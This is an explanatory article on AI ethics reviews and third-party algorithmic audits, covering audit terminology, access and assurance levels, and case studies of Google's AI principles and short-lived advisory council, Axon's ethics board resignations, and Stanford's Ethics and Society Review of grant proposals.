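# AI ethics review and third-party algorithmic audits

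## What ethics reviews and algorithmic audits are

Ethics reviews and algorithmic audits are ways to check whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, meets a standard. In an ethics review, a committee considers what harm a project might do. Some committees can only advise, while others can stop the project. In an algorithmic audit, an auditor uses evidence to check whether an automated system, or the conduct of the organisation that runs it (the audited party), meets stated criteria. Such checks have covered software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces or decides what appears in a social media feed.

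The word "audit" already had two meanings before it was applied to AI. In finance, an outside accountant inspects a company's books with the company's cooperation. In civil rights research, investigators ran field experiments to find out whether housing providers treated people differently by race or another protected trait. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025) traces many tests of AI systems to this second tradition. Until recently, few laws required audits of AI systems, according to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which lists seven laws, directives and bills that now call for audits or assessments of automated systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) covers further proposals, which range from independent audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve AI systems before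 their release.

### How the terms differ

Bogen complains that people use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. These activities differ mainly in the question they address and the kind of answer that would settle it.

An ethics committee considers what could go wrong, usually with a plan, and whether the work should go ahead in this form. Its members rely on judgement, and there is no pass mark. An impact assessment is just as open-ended, but the organisation usually writes it itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as something like a prioritised list of risks. Computer Weekly reports that the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also distinguishes methods by timing, using "impact assessment" for work that anticipates effects and "impact evaluation"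 for the same exercise done afterwards.

"Evaluation" is a broader term, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. An evaluator might report only that a face recognition program errs on 3% of photographs. Someone who adds that the contract allowed 2%, and that the program therefore fails, has begun to audit. The distinction matters to evaluators themselves. Bogen notes that METR, a research organisation that tests models together with leading AI companies, has warned against treating these tests as meaningful oversight.

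The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard definition of an audit, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces: a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. Lam and colleagues add that an audit needs a determinate outcome, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it.

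### Who audits, and what

In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or contractor with a stake in the organisation audits it, and in a third-party audit, an outsider without a stake does. These categories are also used outside AI. In draft guidance on auditing from ISO (2025), a second-party audit is typically an organisation inspecting its supplier.

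Definitions of a "third-party" audit differ on whether the audited party can hire the auditor. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the audited party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply it to ostensibly independent parties engaged to do the audit, such as a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human rights impact of its entrance into Myanmar. Under the definition in *Going pro?*, that was a second-party audit. Lam and colleagues take the middle position that an auditor paid by the audited party can still be independent, given rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The label "third-party" on a report therefore means little unless the reader knows who hired the auditor and on what terms.

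It is also disputed whether testing by people nobody hired counts as auditing. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but say that such work does not conventionally count as auditing. Lam and colleagues agree, but concede that researchers widely cite it as exemplary auditing. The broader usage, which includes such work, seems better, since a tester who states a criterion and shows the evidence has done the main part of an audit.

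Auditors also differ in what they examine. Some audit a system, testing what one program does, such as whether it makes more errors for women than for men. Others audit an organisation, looking at who makes decisions, what rules apply to staff and whether staff follow them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a company may offer the public a chatbot that passes an audit while its own staff use a version with broader permissions. The audit's finding would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a verdict on the company. It would also be a mistake to infer from a firm's good procedures that its tools are unbiased.

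### An audit from start to finish

The first decision is which system, which version and which harms to examine. A legislature may set this scope by law, a client may set it by contract, or an uninvited auditor may choose it alone. Bogen describes a range from exploratory work, with no fixed list of harms, to the measurement of one defined quantity. A narrow scope makes a clear answer easier to reach, but it also makes audit-washing easy, which is the use of a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system is sound. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that called itself "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Accuracy was not the main complaint against the company, which had faced legal action in several places over how it obtained its photographs of faces.

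Audit criteria are the standard against which the auditor compares the evidence. They may come from a statute, a standards body, the company's own promises or, if nobody else has supplied any, the auditor. New York City's hiring law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom a tool moves forward) divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Lam and colleagues, who work with the auditing firm BABL AI, thought a calculation alone was not enough and added criteria on governance and risk assessment. The addition was sensible, but it meant that an auditor was deciding what the law's audit should contain.

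The audited party usually appoints and pays the auditor, although an authority can compel it to hire one. Bogen mentions a 2022 settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Meta to engage an outside reviewer of its system for delivering housing advertisements. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result, but they doubt that this is enough, since an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Economists have tested this concern in an experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India.

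After the company appoints an auditor, the two agree on what the auditor may see and whom the auditor may interview. The company controls most of this access unless a law or contract provides otherwise. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

In principle, the auditor runs the tests. Lam and colleagues distinguish this direct assessment from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the work, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. They prefer verification because it is cheaper at scale and auditors don't have to judge their own tests, but they acknowledge that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Whoever runs the tests, Bogen advises setting the range of acceptable results beforehand, which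 leaves less room to change it after seeing the results.

The auditor then forms a formal conclusion, called an audit opinion, which may be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the evidence does not allow any conclusion on a point, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, which is easy to mistake for a mild pass.

The auditor and client either negotiate what to publish or follow a rule that settles it. Lam and colleagues propose letting the audited party correct factual errors in a draft, then publishing at least the result on each criterion and the overall opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. According to Lam and colleagues, most auditing efforts currently end with no public account of the outcome or the procedure,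 often because of confidentiality agreements.

Auditors usually leave follow-up to others. A regulator may impose a fine, a customer may cancel, or the company may fix the system or, as Raji and colleagues point out, ignore the report. Even a good result goes out of date because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

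### From a principle to a requirement

Many AI standards begin as principles, such as "be transparent" or "be fair". An auditor can do very little with these alone because they contain no audit criteria, which Lam and colleagues define as verifiable or observable conditions clear enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each.

Take an invented case. A housing association uses a program to score applicants for flats, and promises on its website to "be transparent". Nobody can catch it breaking that promise, because nobody can say what a breach would look like. To make the promise enforceable, a regulator would have to supply six things:

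- a named duty-holder: the association's head of lettings;
- a specific requirement: within ten days of each refusal, send the applicant a letter naming the three factors that lowered the score most;
- a test: draw 200 refusals at random from the past year, and pass the association if at least 196 letters went out on time and match the program's records;
- evidence: dated copies of the letters and the scoring records, which the association must keep for two years;
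- someone entitled to check: a city inspector, who draws the sample and opens the files without needing permission;
- a consequence: if the association fails, it must stop using the program until a fresh sample passes.

The inspector needs the scoring records to confirm that the letters are true as well as that they exist, and without the suspension, the head of lettings could fail every year and carry on. The criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for hiring software include some similar requirements. A company must have a party accountable for the risk of bias, define that party's duties and prove that the party has carried them out. One sub-criterion requires that the party have real influence over changes to the product.

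An organisation can pass a precise test without serving its purpose, though. The association could pass with 200 punctual letters that no applicant understands. More generally, Bogen writes that once people optimise a metric, they may neglect the concern behind it, and the metric loses its meaning. Vague standards can also fail. Raji and colleagues point to corporate certificates for environmental and social responsibility, whose subject is so broad that they risk becoming "cheap talk". An enforceable rule therefore needs a narrow test and someone who keeps asking whether the test still reflects the principle.

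### What the auditor can see

Some of the reasons companies restrict auditors' access are legitimate. Cen and Alur list trade secrets, privacy and security, along with the auditor's limited time and skill.

An auditor who has only public information, such as policies, advertisements and published test results, can catch a company contradicting itself or omitting a legally required disclosure. The auditor still has to trust the company's account of how the system behaves.

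With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and records the outputs, without seeing its code, internals or training data. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor can submit the same CV under two names, or invent cases that have not yet come up. Any difference in the results shows how that particular system behaves, provided the company uses the same version in practice. The auditor cannot tell from the outputs what the developers intended or how carefully they worked.

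Internal minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff can establish who knew of a fault and who approved the release anyway. But the company often chooses which files to hand over, so the evidence may be incomplete.

An auditor who has a system's code and training data, but not the finished system, cannot say how it will act. Cen and Alur explain that the same data, or the same training procedure, can produce many different models. Code and training data do reveal design choices, however. Around 2017, they recount, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with access to the formula could have challenged the weighting years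 earlier.

White-box access, the fullest version, includes the trained model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Bogen notes that testers with this access can study why a system fails and try out remedies. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, but accept that it is not always enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues against stopping at that minimum.

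### How sure the auditor can be

An audit's assurance level expresses how confident readers should be in its conclusion, given the work the auditor did. Two auditors may reach the same opinion with different levels of assurance because one did much more work. Auditors in other industries usually offer either "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. The level is separate from the verdict, so an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are bad.

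For developers of the most capable AI models, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, the second of which corresponds to reasonable assurance in finance.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
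| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training of models |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The important difference between levels 2 and 3 is that, up to level 2, the auditor looks mainly for errors and assumes that the company is not lying. Many readers assume that any audit checks for lies, and financial auditors have struggled for years with a public that takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud. Checking for lies is expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, about $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars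 a year at higher levels. In January 2026, they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Four questions help compare ethics reviews and audits, whatever their organisers call them. Who sets the criteria, and could the audited party have picked ones it already met? Who chooses and pays the reviewer? What is the reviewer allowed to see, and who decides? Does a bad result lead to a redesign, a fine, the product's removal from the market, or nothing?

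## Google's AI principles and its ethics council

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested a military contract. It reviewed its own projects against the principles, appointed a short-lived outside council to advise on hard cases, and in 2025 dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Throughout, Google wrote the standard, chose the reviewers and decided what to do with their advice.

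### The protest and the pledges

The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter against it (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, 2018). They asked Google to cancel the project and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). In May, Fortune (2018) relayed a report that about a dozen employees were resigning. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and published its principles days later.

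The principles set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. They also named four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it);
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
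- surveillance that goes against norms accepted internationally;
- systems built for ends that conflict with broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law.

Google called the principles "concrete standards", although objectives such as being socially beneficial are too open-ended to fit that description well. The prohibitions are closer to audit criteria. For example, a missile guidance system would clearly breach the prohibition on weapons. Maven is harder to classify, because software that labels objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone itself, but an officer may use the labels to choose a target. The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", and Google adopted a narrower one. It also said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

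The pledges also included no test of compliance, no outside reviewer and no penalty for breaking them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how the company would be held accountable for keeping them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

### Review by insiders

Within six months Google had built a three-level ethics review. A "responsible innovation" team of ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and others made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the parent company, Alphabet, advised on technical and practical questions. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

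By then Google had completed more than 100 reviews and judged that most projects fitted its principles. It required changes to some projects, including research on reading speech from video, whose team had to explain the benefits for disabled users and the model's limits. It also held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that outside programmers could have used in their own products. The process could therefore stop, at least temporarily, something Google might have sold. But the executives who made the final decisions were also responsible for the business, and outsiders learned of a decision only if Google chose to describe it.

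### A council that lasted nine days

Google had promised to add an external group, and on 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019) named eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included an economist who studied privacy, a philosopher of digital ethics, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a company working on drones, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

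A group of employees wrote a letter calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*). Almost a thousand Google staff, academics and others in the industry signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). On 4 April Google ended the council, writing that it "can't function as we wanted".

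On paper, the council had very little power. Google (2019) gave it a one-paragraph mandate to "consider complex challenges and provide a diverse set of perspectives". It was to meet four times in 2019, after which Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Neither the mandate nor Walker's announcement gave members a right to see product plans, choose which projects to examine, block a launch or receive a reply to their advice. Members also had no protection against removal. Removing James would have met the letter's main demand without giving the council any more power.

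### What the internal reviewers did next

Google's internal reviews continued. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes hundreds of reviews that year, which could end in approval, approval with recommendations or a broader rework. LaMDA, a conversational model, went through eleven reviews.

The review of Imagen, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, is the most informative example. Reviewers worried about fake images of real people and about degrading stereotypes, so Google at first blocked the program from depicting people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because competitors' programs had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, used them to test whether existing software could identify the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Google still withheld Imagen from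 the public, citing, among other reasons, its tendency to depict people with lighter skin. The reviewers had an effect, but the complaints about competitors suggest that a strict rule would have been hard to keep for long.

Google wrote that most of the reviewed projects could launch if their teams applied the reviewers' suggestions. That could mean reviewers caught problems early or rarely objected to anything important. An outsider would need the case files to tell which.

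In 2018 Google pledged to avoid surveillance that broke international norms. Four years later, according to the same report, it was still piloting a method for deciding which projects did so. Reviewers would look at the end use, then at the user, then at possible safeguards, such as a contract term requiring blurred faces. By early 2024 the responsible innovation team had lost its leader and was being restructured, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarises reporting by Wired. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form.

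### The pledges disappear

Google replaced its AI principles on 4 February 2025. The new text drops the four prohibitions and commits the company to projects whose likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It still refers to international law and human rights, but as aims of human oversight and due diligence.

Google's *Responsible AI* gives two main reasons for dropping the pledge on military work. The first is that AI had become a general-purpose technology on which countless organisations were building, and that governments and international bodies had made standards available. The second is that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the campaign group EPIC, calls the change a broken promise and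 complains of vague language. Both descriptions can be right. A company may have honest reasons to change its mind about military work, but a pledge that it can delete whenever it does so doesn't constrain it much.

Five months later Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for AI prototypes, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Biddle obtained the papers through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the intended applications ranged from logistics to "warfighting". In April 2026 Google extended its work to classified systems. The new terms allow use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a press report cited in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

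Under the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, cites experts who say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that obstruct a lawful use.

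The 2018 principles might not have prevented this deal. Google could have argued that injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model. But it would at least have had to make that argument to employees who could cite the pledge.

About a thousand people signed a letter against the 2026 deal, but Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind workers in Britain have since sought a union. This history suggests that the pressure in 2018 came from employees Google could not easily replace, and that the principles put in writing a concession those employees had already won.

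### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its outside advisers longer than Google did. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of academics, digital rights advocates and police officers. One member said at the time that the board was advisory and could not directly affect policy, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. But in 2019 Axon followed the board's advice to keep face recognition off body cameras.

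In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a narrow pilot of a Taser-carrying drone, limited to situations in which the drone might save a life by replacing an officer's gun. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other possible sites of mass shootings. The board had never evaluated that use, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*.

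The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, recalled having "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board. Nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they explained that they also objected to the plan to surround schools with cameras streaming live video.

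Axon then halted the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The board's vote had not stopped the project, but the resignations did, though most of the board was now gone. Axon had not given up on the idea, however, and it later bought a maker of military drones.

### What gives a board force

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier (2023), divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Four safeguards seem to have mattered most at Google and Axon.

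An ethics board needs a mandate that specifies which decisions the company must bring to it and what happens if it objects. Axon's board had a right to be consulted but no way to enforce it, and Google's council had neither. A veto would be stronger, but companies have an obvious reason to withhold it, and outsiders who meet a few times a year may not know enough to use it well.

An ethics board also needs information, because even with a veto it can judge only what it hears about. The Axon AI Ethics Board's 2019 report devoted separate parts to the free exchange of information and to the danger of limiting the scope of the board's input. Google's council would have depended on what Google brought to its meetings.

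A board without a veto can still put pressure on a company if it has the right to publish. Former members of Axon's board could tell the public how they had voted and later explain their reasons. According to the Policing Project, they thought this openness was useful to rival companies, activists and police forces, and perhaps most of all to legislators. Google's plan was weaker because Google itself would have published the summary.

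Members also need protection from dismissal. The best-known attempt to provide it is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta funds the board through a trust, but under the board's charter the trustees cannot remove a member over a content decision. Meta must carry out rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can decline broader policy recommendations. The arrangement shows that a company can bind itself to outside decisions, though Meta limited in advance which decisions would be binding.

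### Do principles change conduct?

Google's history cannot show whether its principles changed its conduct, because nobody knows what the company would have done without them. Research on other codes and commitments provides a little evidence.

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) collected 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, fairness or justice in 68 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant and how to put it into practice. The survey is good evidence of what organisations were willing to promise by 2019, but it did not examine whether any of them kept their promises.

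*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant read 11 short scenarios containing an ethical problem and chose what to do. The researchers told one group to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and observed no effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

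The experiment is a fair test of giving people a code of ethics and doing nothing more. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants had no jobs or deadlines at risk, and a sample of 168 could miss a small effect. The experiment also did not test a code applied by reviewers, like those who held back Google's facial recognition service.

The third study examines the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to the companies' disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%,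 and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. A high score may reflect practices that the company adopted before it made any commitments. The scores therefore measure how well an outsider could verify the commitments, and most companies scored poorly.

### Ethics washing, and the case for voluntary rules

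Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it uses principles or boards to look responsible or delay regulation without changing what it does. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argued that companies were offering ethics as a substitute for law, and proposed tests for telling serious efforts from empty ones. The tests include independent external oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a stable list of standards. Google's principles fail the first test, and since 2025 they have also failed the last. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge against the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped write.

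Defenders of voluntary rules argue that companies can adopt them faster than legislatures can pass laws. Google had principles about three months after the press revealed its part in Maven. Companies can also learn by applying rules to real products, as Google's reviewers did when they worked out what to ask about surveillance. Lawmakers can then borrow what works and see where the voluntary rules were inadequate. Even a weak pledge gives employees and journalists something to quote, which is partly why Google's removal of its pledge in 2025 attracted so much attention.

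"Ethics washing" seems too harsh a label for everything Google did, because letting Maven lapse and withholding a facial recognition service both cost it potential business. The charge fits the outside council better, because Google could present the council as independent scrutiny while giving it no means to scrutinise anything. Speed is a reason to start with voluntary rules, but not to keep relying on them seven years later, when the company may want to do what it promised not to do.

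### Boards with binding power in 2026

Google now has an internal body that can block the release of new AI models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves these releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, only makes recommendations about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability).

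OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest formal power. Under OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its members are directors of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, so they are a step removed from management but are not outsiders. Because OpenAI made these commitments to two state officials, it can't quietly delete them as Google deleted its pledges.

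The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors, but they do not vote on individual models. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decision about a post, but not its decision to release an AI model. None of the four companies has given an outside ethics board a general veto over its AI products.

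## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of research funding

The advisers at Google and Axon had little power over a project beyond the threat to resign. At Stanford University, a panel of academics reviews AI projects for possible harm to society, and researchers do not receive their grants until the review is over. Stanford set up this Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 because its existing research review committees did not consider such harm.

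### Why ordinary committees miss most AI harms

American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve most research on people before it starts. They have far more power than the company boards. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the federal policy, under which an IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal. An IRB can also suspend a study later if researchers break its conditions or if subjects come to unexpected serious harm. The system grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which government researchers left Black men untreated, and it protects the subjects of research.

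Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with or intervene on, or whose identifiable private information they use. Much AI research has no human subjects by this definition. A team that trains a program to rank job applicants, using old records with the names removed, may never need an IRB's approval, although employers could later use the program to reject thousands of people.

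If the team also interviews recruiters, an IRB does have jurisdiction, but it still should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. That sentence remains in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The limit exists because an IRB that could refuse a study over what somebody might do with the results would have a say over nearly all research. Even Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* concedes that worries about overreach are not unreasonable.

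Some reformers would slightly widen what IRBs consider. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs try to reduce the risks that research itself poses to bystanders. That would cover a pedestrian near a driverless car test, but probably not an applicant whom the ranking program rejects years later. Microsoft's research ethics programme, which dates from 2013, does consider effects on communities and societies, but Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, call that breadth unfortunately rare.

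### How the review works

Bernstein and the other founders of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) made it a condition of grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), because most AI researchers there could avoid the institutional review board (IRB) but still needed funding.

Applicants add a statement of about one page to their proposal. The instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggest that applicants name each risk, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a design decision that applies the principle. For example, if employers might use a new sensor to spy on staff, the principle could be that wearers control the data, and the commitment could be to run the software on the wearer's own device. The founders began to require remedies because early applicants named risks and then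 argued that those risks were unlikely.

HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the ESR only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, one from the project's broad field and one from a complementary field. The panel has included computer scientists, philosophers, historians and anthropologists. Each reader writes comments and gives a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), which the applicants never see. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then decides which proposals to recommend at once and which ones need a response from their teams.

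All applicants receive the reviewers' comments without names, because reviewer and applicant may be colleagues. Teams that must respond then discuss the comments with the panel's chairs, by email or in a meeting. According to Stanford University, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and the team's written replies and new commitments become addenda to its statement. The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the two sides cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide, so the ESR can delay a grant and argue against it but cannot veto it.

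The responses the panel accepts from researchers vary a good deal. One large project proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would displace teachers, whose data the team would use, and whether a program rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to a design that assumes a teacher in the room, to tests with diverse groups of students, and to working with experts on educational equity. Anyone could later check the first commitment by seeing whether the finished design needed a teacher.

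A team building stress sensors for workplaces promised less. In its statement, the team said only that it would take users' control and privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team responded with measures to protect data but did not address what would happen once companies sold the technology. It eventually agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in all its papers on the project. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk, although an employer that wanted to monitor its staff could ignore the papers.

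### What changed in the first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It required a response from all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%), three of which had to respond more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

A perfect pass rate could mean that the panel improved the projects or that it approved them without real scrutiny. Bernstein and colleagues compared the seed applicants' statements with the panel's comments and found that the panel had raised at least one risk the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 projects. Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data (18 projects). Panel members most often raised harm to particular groups (11), followed by deliberate misuse and the exclusion of affected people from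 the design (8 each).

It is harder to show that researchers acted on the panel's comments. Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said that the ESR had influenced their project's design. Among those whose teams had to respond to the panel, the figure was 67%. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer, whose team was designing technology for buildings, said the review might "flip our whole research approach" and make privacy the main question. Six others expected some influence but were too early in their projects to identify it, and five reported no change. The remaining interviewee thought the comments could have changed the project, but they concerned data that the team had already collected.

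There are several reasons to discount these self-reports. Grantees may avoid criticizing a process run for a funder they hope to approach again. The ESR's founders evaluated it themselves, though they had outsiders conduct the interviews. They also acknowledge that they did not know how the researchers had behaved beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the ESR. Above all, there was no comparison group, so the evaluation cannot show whether a team that added privacy protections after the review would have added them anyway.

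The sample was also small. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. If the ESR influenced none of the twelve seed projects that did not answer, the true share would be below 40%. The 58% figure could also be too low, because the survey left out the six large projects, all of which the panel had questioned. HAI could run a stronger test by sending a random half of its low-risk proposals through the review. A year later, outside experts could compare the designs without knowing which teams had taken part.

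The survey is better evidence that researchers will tolerate the process, since every respondent was willing to submit to it again. But 37% of those whose teams had not needed to respond during the review would submit again only if HAI required it, which suggests that a voluntary service would lose many of them.

### From 2021 to 2026

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for a total of more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. Applicants and reviewers raised concerns about bias in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These percentages do not measure how many designs changed.

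The same letter describes researchers who planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that someone could use the program to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

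Stanford HAI still uses the review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, requires the one-page statement, and lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria.

Other papers, including *Vulnerability in research ethics* and *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing Participatory Science*, have held up Stanford as an example for funders. This praise is not evidence that the review changes research, and it is easier to find than universities that have copied the review. The Stanford team urged the NSF to ask applicants about possible harms as well as benefits. The NSF currently asks about "broader impacts", and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that funders' wording gives applicants little incentive to mention negative ones.

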